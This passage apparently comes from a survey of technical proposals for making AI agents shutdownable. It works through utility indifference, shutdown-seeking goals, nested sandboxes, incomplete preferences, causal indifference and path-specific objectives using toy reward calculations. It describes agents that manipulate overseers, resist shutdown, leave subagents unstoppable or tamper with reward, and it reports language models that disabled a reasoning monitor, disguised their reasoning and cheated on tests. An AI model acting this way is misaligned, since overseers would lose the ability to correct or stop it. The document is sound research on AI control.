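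In the persuasion example, the task reward is 10 if the agent leaves the overseer alone and 9 if it persuades them. If R_shutdown is 0 for an agent that shuts down, the compensation is 10 after leaving the overseer alone and 9 after persuading them. The expected reward is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 for leaving the overseer alone and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9 for persuading them. Persuasion still cuts the chance of a shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1, but the agent gains nothing from this, so it would leave the overseer alone even if persuasion lowered the task reward by only 0.01.

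### Managing the news

The agent maximises an average over the cases in which the overseer lets it continue. Persuasion changes how often those cases occur, which no longer matters to the agent, but the agent might also be able to change which cases they are.

Suppose the task gives a reward of 10 in good worlds and 2 in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. If the overseer's request is independent of which world it is, the agent's score is 6. If the agent can arrange for the overseer to request a shutdown in exactly the bad worlds, it continues only in good worlds. Its expected task reward, given that it continues, is then 10, and it receives the same amount as compensation on shutdown. Its score rises from 6 to 10, so it would give up almost 4 units to make the arrangement. But the average reward from the task itself is only 5, because the agent earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise,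 whereas an agent that was never stopped would average 6.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that pays the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. The agent can watch the toss, which scores 5, or build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails, which scores 10. They connect this with the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Lewis called that an irrational policy of "managing the news".

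The same reasoning applies to people. An agent without access to its own button could commit to acting destructively whenever things go badly, so that someone switches it off. If its overseers tend to step in just when it is about to earn a high reward, it has a reason to change that tendency. The agent will also take wild gambles. Suppose one project pays a certain 9, and another pays 10 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing. An agent that can arrange its own shutdown in the other ninety-nine cases scores 10 on the gamble, so it prefers the gamble.

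By the definition in the previous section, such an agent has an instrumental control incentive on the request. Suppose the overseer, left alone, would have let it continue in every world. Resetting the request to that value, with everything else unchanged, lowers the expected reward from 10 to 6. Carey and Everitt say that indifference methods remove this incentive, and they draw the utility-indifferent agent as one that imagines D1 has no effect on H. That fits the persuasion example, where the request carries no information about how well the task would go, but not the example with good and bad worlds. There the agent has made the request informative about which world it is in, and conditioning on H=1 uses that information, as an observation would. Under the intervention do(H=1), good and bad worlds stay equally likely whatever the agent arranges, and the score stays at 6. Soares and colleagues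 suspected that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and a later design, causal indifference, uses this intervention.

### Neglected switches and unstoppable subagents

An agent that chooses D1 as if no shutdown request will come puts no value on anything that matters only if one does. The entry *Utility indifference* in the online reference work Arbital calls for an AI that wants to keep its off switch and neither prevents anyone from pressing it nor causes them to. The compensation gives the agent no reason to keep the switch. Carey and Everitt note that the agent also need not maintain equipment used only for shutdown, or make sure it receives the right instruction.

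Subagents are a harder case, because the compensation cancels any penalty the designer sets for leaving them running after a shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop on request reduces the task reward from 10 to 9.9, and that R_shutdown deducts 1,000 if the machines keep going after a shutdown. If the agent does the extra work, it scores 9.9 with or without a request. If it skips the work, it expects −1,000 from R_shutdown, but the compensation rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so it scores 10 with or without a request. The agent therefore skips the work, however large the penalty and however small the saving.

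Soares and colleagues think this failure is harder to fix than managing the news. They want the agent to behave exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser until the request comes, and an ordinary reward maximiser would put no resources into making its machines stoppable. They report that Armstrong's own version of the compensation avoids the failure but still leads the agent to act on false beliefs and so take bad gambles. Designers also cannot simply tell the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what it takes, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could stop. They leave open how many resources the agent should use. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can give the human control, but only under strong assumptions, one of which is that the agent can still obey at D2 regardless of what it did at D1.

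### An agent whose goal is to shut down

Utility indifference needs a precise balance between two rewards. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) think building that balance into an AI would be considerably harder than giving it a single simple goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* they propose an agent whose only final goal is to shut down. Designers could teach this goal by giving the agent a large reward each time it presses a shutdown button during training.

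Such an agent is useless if it can easily reach the shutdown button. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a model by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except an inescapable "death" state worth zero. The best policy is to go straight to the death state, which is fairly safe but gets no work done. Goldstein and Robinson therefore put obstacles between the agent and the button. For example, the designers might lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. The agent then has to complete the tasks to be shut down, unless it learns to hack the safe and switches itself off. The goal therefore also acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

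Another advantage of shutdown as a goal is that an agent that has shut down cannot keep checking whether it succeeded. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite sure that it has made them, so it may go on making and counting paperclips without end.

The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that the agent will manipulate people into stopping it. If the agent in the persuasion example gets 10 for a shutdown and 0 for continuing, it expects 4 if it leaves the overseer alone and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 if it provokes them. The diagram still has a path from D1 through H to the reward, and the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the request, but it now pushes the overseer toward shutdown.

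Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers can make provocation a poor route to the goal. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone, but has not yet reached its goal. Doing the assigned work would then be the quicker way for the agent to reach its goal. They add that a misbehaving agent fails safely, because its overseers can switch it off and try again with better obstacles. Their example is an agent that draws disturbing pictures instead of the cute animals it is supposed to draw.

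The reply works for disturbing pictures but is weaker for an agent that can do serious harm, because the harm comes before the slow shutdown, and the threat deters only an agent that cares how soon it stops. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and then deploying agents with ordinary goals. This avoids manipulation of users but gives up the tripwire in deployment, where it would matter most. They acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal, so it would allow shutdown but not necessarily other corrections.

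*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) goes further in removing the overseer from the agent's route to shutdown. Its agent has shutdown as its primary goal and a useful task as its secondary one, and it runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from D1 to S that does not pass through H. An agent clever enough to manipulate its overseer should find this direct route easier. Conitzer suggests letting the agent open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about other people's beliefs, or setting up a website that shuts the agent down if anyone visits it, since an agent that can manipulate people could presumably get someone to visit.

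Conitzer lists what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there must be a weaker one that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI at some level between the two before they try anything stronger. That AI must escape and press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger systems. If all this holds, nobody creates a dangerous AI, but Conitzer offers the argument mainly to show how much it assumes. The agent might, for instance, delay pressing the button while it rearranges the world to make sure its shutdown succeeds. Or people might come to depend on an agent that later escapes.

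The assumption about people looks the most fragile. When the safeguard works, the AI shuts down, and the company running it will see a broken product. The easiest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer raises this worry and notes that it applies to any plan that relies on shutting AI down when something looks wrong. The proposal's best feature is that developers can combine it with other safety methods, including a secondary goal that is as harmless as they can make it.

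### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces the difficulty of balancing rewards to these designs' shared assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, this means that if the agent has no preference between two options, any slight improvement to one makes it prefer that one. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, slightly improving the long run may lead it to resist shutdown, while slightly improving the short run makes it seek shutdown. A fixed reward therefore has to be exactly right once influence takes little effort.

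Preferences can be incomplete, however. In Thornley's example, a person has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the three flavours can represent these preferences. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs with the same shutdown time but none between runs with different shutdown times, however good or bad the runs are. Clark's argument that an override lowers the attainment of almost any goal assumes complete preferences, and Clark concedes that it does not cover such an agent.

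Thornley defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. When an action's effect on the length of the run is certain, the agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Outside toy problems, almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proves that in those cases, under some further conditions, the agent maximises the sum, over all lengths, of its expected reward given that length, ignoring how likely each length is.

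In the persuasion example, a run can have two lengths. If the agent leaves the overseer alone, it gets 0 when stopped early and 10 when not, which sums to 10. If it persuades them, it gets −1 and 9, which sums to 8. It therefore leaves the overseer alone, and the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 do not affect its choice. This holds whatever the agent wants from its runs. Thornley's running example of a misaligned agent cares only about paperclips, and it would also refuse to give up paperclips to run for longer.

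Incomplete preferences might not last. Someone who prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid it, and the knife edge would return. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any trade that would leave it with something worse than it once had. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options govern present choices. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can do this, and it plainly can.

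Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* whether training can produce the pattern. Their agents collected coins in small grids and could reach some of them only by pressing a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices, and the reward for a coin shrank if the agent had already chosen that run length more than an equal share of the time. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first two attempts, its coins in the third are multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. Because the agent cannot remember its choices, it can even them out only by choosing at random.

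On 200 unseen grids, agents trained with the two methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the lengths. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness, the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the length it has chosen. Their usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained in the ordinary way, perhaps because random choice reduces overfitting. A language model that chose among written options for similar grids scored 0.96 on neutrality and the maximum on usefulness. These results show that training can instil the pattern in small problems and that it carries over to new problems of the same kind. None of the agents had an overseer to persuade, so the claim that agents that choose randomly will leave an overseer alone still depends on Thornley's proof.

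The main objection to that measure of usefulness, made in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is that it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Suppose the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run one worth 4. An agent that chooses each run half the time collects 3 on average, and one that always presses the button to delay shutdown collects 4. If the larger coin is worth 400, the figures are 201 and 400, yet both agents still count as perfectly useful. The paper compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that keeping the money is better whether or not he goes to jail. Both ignore how their own choices affect which case they end up in. Longer runs often allow an agent to do more good, so the paper calls the loss a high "safety tax" and doubts that the evidence of resistance to shutdown is strong enough to justify it.

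Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that scored well on that measure would reliably choose the longer run, and they regard this preference as the source of resistance to shutdown. They therefore see the loss as a consequence of the property they want. The loss is also smaller outside the grids, where an agent that follows Thornley's rule no longer chooses between run lengths that are certain, and so would not abandon its work at random. It would still do nothing merely to keep itself running, even when its users would like it to.

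Thornley's rule does not remove every reason to interfere. If the length of a run counts only the time that the agent itself is running, the agent has a reason to build a subagent that goes on making paperclips after the agent stops, because this improves the short run. Counting the subagents' time as well, as the variable S does, would remove that reason, but training would then have to teach the agent the broader meaning of stopping. The agent also has a reason to interfere in the example of the good and bad worlds. If shutdown is possible but not certain whether or not the agent interferes, an agent that leaves the request alone gets 0 for the short run and 6 for the long one, while an agent that arranges its shutdown for the bad worlds gets 0 and 10. An agent following the rule therefore arranges its shutdown for the bad worlds, as the utility-indifferent agent does.

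## Training the agent to ignore its effect on the overseer

Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped. Another family of designs instead changes how training scores the agent's actions. In the real world, the agent's first action affects the overseer's request. These designs score the action in a model where it has no such effect, so the agent gains nothing from influencing the request.

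### Causal indifference

Causal indifference keeps the two rewards from utility indifference, R_normal for the task and R_shutdown for stopping properly. The agent chooses its policies for D1 and D2 to maximise

E[R_normal | do(H=1)] + E[R_shutdown | do(H=0)].

The objective fixes the request as "continue" in the first term and "shut down" in the second, so D1 has no influence on the request. The objective also does not include the probability of either request. In the persuasion example, leaving the overseer alone scores 10 + 0 and persuading scores 9 + 0, however persuasive the agent is.

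Both terms always count, so the agent has a reason to prepare for both requests. For the agent that writes control software for a building site, making the machines stoppable lowers the task reward from 10 to 9.9, and machines that keep going after a shutdown bring a penalty of 1,000. The agent now scores 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 if it makes them stoppable and 10 − 1,000 = −990 if it doesn't. Causal indifference has no compensation to cancel that penalty, as utility indifference does, so the agent avoids building subagents that it cannot shut down. Carey and Everitt prove a general version. Their result for utility indifference requires that the agent be able to obey whatever it did at D1, whereas causal indifference requires only that some action at D1 leave it able to obey.

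The designers decide how much task reward the agent will give up for a safe shutdown. They can weight the task and shutdown terms differently, and on the building site any weight on shutdown above about one in ten thousand is enough. The designers also choose the penalty, which in Carey and Everitt's proof must be large enough to outweigh the task reward even for an agent that disobeys only occasionally. But with a penalty of 1,000 and equal weights, the agent would give up a whole unit of task reward to cut the chance of a runaway machine from one in a thousand to zero. This is a milder form of the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues.

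Because the agent learns the request only after D1, it also has a reason to gather resources that would be useful under either reward and to put off decisions that depend on which reward will apply.

### Taylor's paperclip game

Carey and Everitt trace causal indifference to Jessica Taylor, whose 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. Taylor's version has no fixed weights. It draws the request from the way the agent is expected to behave. Let d be the agent's expected mix of actions and d′ a mix it might switch to. The score of d′ is

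v_d(d′) = E[R(A′, H_A)], with A drawn from d and A′ drawn separately from d′.

A′ is the action that earns the reward, and H_A is the request that would have followed A. A mix is optimal if no alternative scores higher against it.

In Taylor's example, the agent has four actions, and the humans press a shutdown button if it makes ten paperclips. The reward is the number of paperclips unless somebody presses the button, in which case it favours shutting down.

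| Action | Is the button pressed? | Reward if not pressed | Reward if pressed | Score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent always makes ten paperclips, the overseer always presses the button, and shutting down would then score 10. If the agent always shuts down, the overseer never presses the button, and making ten paperclips would then score 10. The only stable policy is to do each half the time.

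The agent neither presses nor destroys the button, as the designers intended. But its real reward is always zero, since it makes paperclips exactly when the humans will stop it and shuts down exactly when they won't. The objective makes it treat the button as independent of its choice, even though in this game the button depends only on that choice.

### Ignoring the signs of a shutdown

Cutting H off from all its causes also makes the agent ignore evidence about the request. A comment on Taylor's post describes an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. The agent is rewarded for a paperclip if the button is pressed and for a staple if it is not, so it should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But if the paperclip reward is even slightly larger, the agent always makes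 paperclips, because the model used to score it treats the button as independent of the coin. One reply defended this behaviour on the grounds that the coin matters only through the button, and the agent is supposed to ignore the button's influence. The commenter answered that a good agent would notice signs of a coming shutdown and start limiting the damage, without trying to change the outcome.

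Because the agent ignores how likely a shutdown is, it can also accept bad bets. Suppose the overseer has announced a shutdown and has only a 1% chance of relenting. Someone offers the agent a bet that adds 6 to its reward if it continues running and subtracts 4 if it is shut down. If causal indifference weights both terms equally, the agent values the bet at 6 − 4 = 2 and accepts it. The bet's actual expected value is 0.01 × 6 − 0.99 × 4 = −3.9.

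A more dangerous problem arises when overseers try to shut the agent down and fail. Designers could build causal indifference physically, with a hidden device that occasionally jams the shutdown button or presses it unprompted, and reward the agent only when the device does so. Nothing the agent does to the button then affects its reward. But when the button jams, overseers who meant to press it will try something else, such as cutting the power or, in the extreme case, bombing the building. This would reduce the task reward, so the agent gains by making sure that overseers with a jammed button do not resist, for instance by manipulating them beforehand. The agent therefore has an incentive to control whether overseers want to shut it down, even though it has none to control whether they press the button. Telling overseers to do nothing when the button jams would remove the problem in theory,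 but relying on this seems unwise.

The design also gives the agent no reason to keep the overseer well informed. Carey and Everitt show this with the chatbot model in which manipulation stops half of the dissatisfied users from asking for a shutdown. They add a small reward for the act of manipulating. The causally indifferent chatbot manipulates users to collect that reward and obeys every request it gets, but some users who should have asked it to stop never do. The human's expected utility is −¼, worse than with an immediate shutdown.

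### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea from a single request to any part of the world that designers would rather the agent did not use as a tool. They call this "delicate state", meaning state that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible outcomes, as with people's political beliefs, or designers may not trust themselves to write one. The agent may be able to alter the mechanism that would punish it. The law may forbid the reward, as it would for an agent rewarded for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as a judge should apply the law without regard to the political consequences. An overseer's decision seems to fit this last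 case best. Designers could reward the agent when the overseer makes the decision they think is correct, but then the overseer would no longer be an independent check.

The designers choose the delicate state, Z, and a default action, ā. They then score a candidate action a as follows.

1. Assume that the agent will follow its current policy at all later decisions, which leaves one decision to analyse.
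2. Work out what value Z would take if the agent took the default action.
3. Work out everything else as if the agent took action a, but wherever Z affects something, use the value from step 2.
4. Add up the reward.

Step 3 defines the modified model. It contains every variable of the original, but no change in the agent's action can reach Z. Over several time steps, the cut has to remove the arrows from the agent's actions to Z and also the arrows to Z from the rest of the world. Otherwise the agent could influence an overseer indirectly, say by editing the logs that the overseer reads. The resulting score is

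E[R(a, Z_ā)],

the reward expected from a with Z as it would have been under ā. The full definition subtracts the expected reward of the default action, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect the choice.

In the persuasion example, Z is the overseer's request. If the agent leaves the overseer alone, which is the default, a request comes with probability 0.4. Under the path-specific objective, leaving the overseer alone scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and persuading scores 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the agent does not persuade. The score of 5 is also the nested counterfactual in the test for an incentive. That test checks for the gain of 3 that persuasion brings through its effect on the request, whereas the path-specific objective includes only the loss of 1 through all other paths.

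This score provably removes the incentive. An agent that maximises it behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser in the modified model, so it can have only the incentives that the modified graph allows. That graph has no directed path from the agent's action to Z, and an instrumental control incentive on Z requires such a path.

The agent can still respond to the request. The overseer has already decided by the time the agent reaches D2, so D2 has no effect on H for the training to remove. If the reward includes a fine of 20 for running after a shutdown request, the agent obeys at D2 as before, and at D1 it no longer has a reason to prevent the request. A fine alone could not produce both results.

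Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, one that blocks the path from D1 to H. Causal indifference sets the request from outside, so nothing the agent sees can predict it. The path-specific score instead uses the request that would have followed the default action, and that request still depends on its other causes. Under this score, an agent that sees the coin land heads expects the button press, because the press would have followed the default action too, and so it would refuse the bad bet.

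The problem of overseers who resist the agent remains whenever an action would have changed their request. Suppose the agent's plan would alarm an overseer who would have allowed the default action. In the modified model, the overseer is alarmed but still requests "continue". If the model predicts that this overseer would look for another way to stop the agent, the agent gains by calming them down. Designers could avoid this by treating the overseer's beliefs and every other means of intervening as delicate, along with the request.

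The objective also removes a useful deterrent. Suppose the persuasion example includes a reckless action that earns 12 if it runs but leads the overseer to request a shutdown 95% of the time. An ordinary agent expects 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 from this action and avoids it. The path-specific objective instead uses the 0.6 chance of running that applies when the overseer is left alone, so the action scores 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. This beats the 6 for leaving the overseer alone, so the agent acts recklessly. It will not hide its actions from the overseer to avoid a shutdown, but the prospect of a shutdown will not restrain it either. The arrangement is safe only if the overseer can stop the action before it does harm.

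### Choosing the baseline

The value that replaces Z has to come from somewhere. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources, which they call baselines.

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | What it would be if a policy they trust were acting | A simulator of the whole system |
| Rule | What a chosen rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how the state usually changes |
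| Frozen state | Its present value | A record of that value, and little expected change |

They regard the trusted policy as the most principled baseline and the other two as approximations to it. Whichever baseline designers use, its value must not depend on the agent's present action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. It also must not depend on the policy the agent is learning, or the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply.

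For an overseer's request, the choice of baseline changes what the agent does. Freezing the request at its present value of "continue" makes the agent plan as though no shutdown will ever come. On the building site it then scores 10 for skipping the extra work and 9.9 for doing it, so it leaves the machines impossible to stop, as the utility-indifferent agent does. With a trusted-policy baseline under which a request comes with probability 0.4, doing the work scores 0.6 × 9.9 = 5.94 and skipping it scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −394, so the agent does the work.

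Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the frozen baseline in a small simulated world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route always gets the agent there, but the ice cream melts first. The short route is quick, but a person is standing in it, next to a river. The delicate state is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
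| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. The experimenters also computed a corrected return, which the agents never saw in training, that deducts 11 for barging. On that measure the ordinary agent gets −1. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it expects no reward from the short way, even if it barges. It takes the long way and gets 1 on both measures.

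Another test used an agent that acts at random one time in ten. Sometimes it knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short way, because the frozen value is now "in the river". Its average reward is 1.43 and its corrected return is 0.9. The agent takes advantage of the change but does not try to cause it. With an overseer, the equivalent would be carrying on when the overseer freely decides to allow it.

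In this world a designer could penalise barging directly, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty. The experiment shows the mechanism working as the theory predicts, but its world has only one delicate variable, which has two values and which the designers can observe perfectly. An overseer's state of mind cannot be reduced to a single two-valued variable, and designers cannot observe it perfectly.

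A badly chosen baseline can also make the agent useless. If the designers had assumed that the person was already in the river, the short way would have scored 10, and the agent would have walked up to the person and stayed there.

### Why an experiment cannot measure the score

The path-specific score describes a situation in which the agent takes one action while the overseer reacts to another. Nobody can observe such a situation directly. This usually matters, but it did not in the persuasion example, because the reward there depended only on the request and the cost of persuasion.

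Suppose an agent can write a program by method A, the default, or by method B. Each method produces a flawed program half the time. If the overseer lets the program run, the reward is 10 for a sound program and 2 for a flawed one. The overseer requests a shutdown exactly when the program is flawed. To score method B, we need to know how the overseer would have reacted to the program from A, and the reward from the program that B produces.

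- If the same jobs go wrong under both methods, the overseer allows the half of the jobs in which B's program is sound, and the score is ½ × 10 = 5.
- If the jobs that go wrong under one method go right under the other, the overseer allows only the jobs in which B's program is flawed, and the score is ½ × 2 = 1.
- If the two methods fail independently, the score is ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 3.

If an experimenter assigns jobs to the two methods at random, half the programs from each method will be flawed, however many jobs there are, and this result is consistent with all three answers.

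The problem comes from the quality of the program, which depends on the agent's action and affects the reward both directly and through the overseer. The objective keeps the direct route and removes the one through the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that a path-specific effect is impossible to identify from experiments if and only if some variable plays this double role. Such variables are hard to avoid when an agent acts over several time steps, because the state of the world after the first step affects both the delicate state and the later rewards. Generally, only effects within a single step avoid the problem.

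A simulator removes the obstacle because it can replay the same case with a different action. Designers run it with the default action and record the random inputs and the delicate state. They then run it with the candidate action, using the same random inputs and holding the delicate state at its recorded value. In the programming example, this would show which jobs go wrong under both methods. But the result may not hold outside the simulator. Two simulators that match every experiment could still give different answers, such as 5 and 1, so designers have to justify the simulator's assumptions about individual cases, which would be difficult for a simulator of an overseer's reactions.

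An inaccurate estimate can make the agent choose badly, but it cannot restore the agent's incentive to control the overseer, because every baseline in the table removes the path from the agent's action to the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues found that computing the score added less than 15% to training time in a simulated content recommender. They see more serious obstacles in deciding which variables the graph should contain, in observing things like beliefs, and in the ethical question of what should count as delicate.

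### Earlier designs that follow the same scheme

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with particular baselines. Everitt and colleagues suggested one, with a frozen-state baseline, for the recommender that gains clicks by changing its users' opinions. Designers learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender according to the frozen model. The real user's opinions may still change, but the change no longer affects the reward.

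A similar approach applies when the overseer corrects the agent by retraining it. The overseer's feedback then determines the agent's reward function, so the agent can gain by influencing the feedback. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this feedback tampering and notes that the known remedies work by removing causal links. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced counterfactual reward functions, which Farquhar and colleagues interpret as a trusted-policy baseline. The agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if a trusted policy had been acting while the overseer gave feedback. The 2019 paper also describes judging future states by the current reward function, which again holds the delicate state fixed. Farquhar and colleagues also classify decoupled approval, which collects feedback on an action other than the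 one the agent took, as a trusted-policy design.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) starts from how to build the agent. It uses two diagrams, one for a learning world and one for a planning world. The agent acts in the learning world and learns from it. The planning world is a model that the agent's designers have deliberately made inaccurate. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the learning world.

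Holtman's agent with a stop button is an example. In the learning world, pressing the button switches the agent into a mode in which it does nothing. The planning world has no such mode, so the agent plans as if pressing the button made no difference and has no direct reason to guard the button. Its program makes it stop regardless of its reward. But the planning world in effect fixes the request at "continue", so the agent gets no reward there for making its machines stoppable.

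A second agent receives its reward function through a terminal that lets people correct it. Suppose the current function rewards making paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or make none and type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 for anything. An agent that plans with an accurate model types in the new function. Holtman points out that it would fight people to do so even with only a 1% chance of winning. In the altered planning world, the arrows to later rewards start from the terminal's present signal instead of its future signals. Tampering no longer changes any later reward, and the agent would forgo 10 paperclips by doing it, so it makes paperclips. An earlier version by Holtman got the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to the reward, much like the compensation in utility indifference. The design based on diagrams needs no such term, and the diagrams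 show why the agent behaves this way.

The general method is to find every path from a decision through the chosen variable to the reward, then delete or redirect arrows until no such path remains. Deleting the reward would also remove these paths, but the agent would then do nothing useful. The difficulty in Holtman's design, as in the others, is keeping the altered world close enough to the real one for the agent's plans to be worth carrying out.

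The people in the planning world can react strangely to the alteration. In earlier simulations of the terminal agent, they end up attacking it because their terminal does not work, so the agent has a reason to prepare for a conflict that the real overseers would have no reason to start. The stop-button agent also has an indirect motive to block access to its button, since it may find that threatening people gets it more paperclips and that threats work better if the button is blocked first. Both are forms of the problem with the jammed button, and Holtman concludes that designers need several independent safeguards because no technique brings the risk to zero.

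### Tests in games and on language models

An agent that has no incentive to influence its overseer also has no incentive to teach or warn them. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a defender who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an attacker sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. With ordinary training, the defender bluffs by defending when it is weak. When trained on a path-specific objective, which leaves out the link from its choice to the attacker's, it retreats when weak, which is the honest policy. In the other game, one player knows a number and sends a message to another player, who bets on what the number is. The first player's reward depends only on that bet. A correct bet earns it a reward, but in one round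 in ten a particular wrong bet earns it more. The path-specific agent learns nothing here, because it can earn a reward only by influencing the other player.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects the deceptive ones. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from and a check of every possible situation, which would be hard outside toy problems. With an overseer, cutting the whole link removes useful reports along with manipulation. An agent that sees a danger the overseer has missed gets no reward for mentioning it, unless designers reward honest reporting separately.

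No published work appears to have trained a language model on a path-specific objective. The closest attempt is probably *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), which scores the agent in a similar way but doesn't use causal diagrams. The agent can refuse any update (a change to its goal or a shutdown) without penalty. Training scores each action by the long-run reward the agent predicts if it takes that action and refuses updates, even when it actually accepts them, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

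In the persuasion example, leaving the overseer alone would score 10 and persuading 9, plus the bonus in either case if the agent accepts a shutdown. The agent therefore leaves the overseer alone and accepts. It avoids interfering only when that would lower its score, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel lowers the score at least slightly. The basic score still gives the agent a reason to avoid creating subagents that accept correction, because it can freely refuse only updates to itself. Hudson's extension removes that reason by letting the agent refuse updates to its subagents too, and it adds a penalty for creating uncorrectable ones. The extension assumes that designers can list the actions that create uncorrectable subagents.

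Hudson trained agents this way in small grid worlds. In one, the agent on its way to a goal has to pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It usually took the intended route and accepted the request, which agents trained by four other methods almost never did.

The language-model experiment changed only the prompt. Hudson gave three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could submit any code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of cases. That rate fell to 1.0% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

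The models still cheated on the tests in about 92% of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. This is expected, because the method changes how an agent treats correction but not its original goal. The result shows that current models can understand such an objective and follow it when told to, but not that training would instil it or that a model would keep to it when a prompt pushed against it. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust and leaves that test for later work.

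## How the learning algorithm treats overrides and delayed effects

Path-specific objectives remove the incentive by scoring each action in a model where it has no effect on the overseer. Some standard learning algorithms do something similar without such a model, because their rule for crediting earlier actions with later rewards gives no credit for preventing an intervention. Two agents with the same reward and overseer but different learning algorithms can therefore differ in whether they learn to prevent interventions.

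### When the overseer overrides an action

Instead of shutting an agent down, an overseer can briefly take control and make it do something else. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how this affects an agent that is still learning by trial and error. Many such agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of what comes next. Two standard algorithms value what comes next differently:

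- Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
- Sarsa moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ Q(s′, a_next).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the action taken in that state, which may be one the overseer imposed.

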